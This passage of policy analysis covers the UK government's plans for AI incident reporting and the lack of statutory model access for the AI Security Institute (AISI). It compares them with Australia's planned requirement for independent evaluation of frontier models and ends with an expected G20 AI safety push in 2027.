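Narayan promised in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. In that case, the duty would not improve AISI's access to models.

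On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should have to report incidents and let independent experts assess how well they manage risk. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he only asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The reported measures did not include a bill giving AISI a right to access models.

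Australia has made a firmer commitment. On 10 November its government announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce the rule. This is not yet law. The Australian committee suggested that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Australia accepted AISI's tests as meeting the requirement, developers would have a commercial reason to keep sending AISI their models, even if British law did not require it.

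Burnham is aiming for an international agreement on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Unless Parliament acts sooner, AISI will probably have to rely on voluntary access for at least another year.
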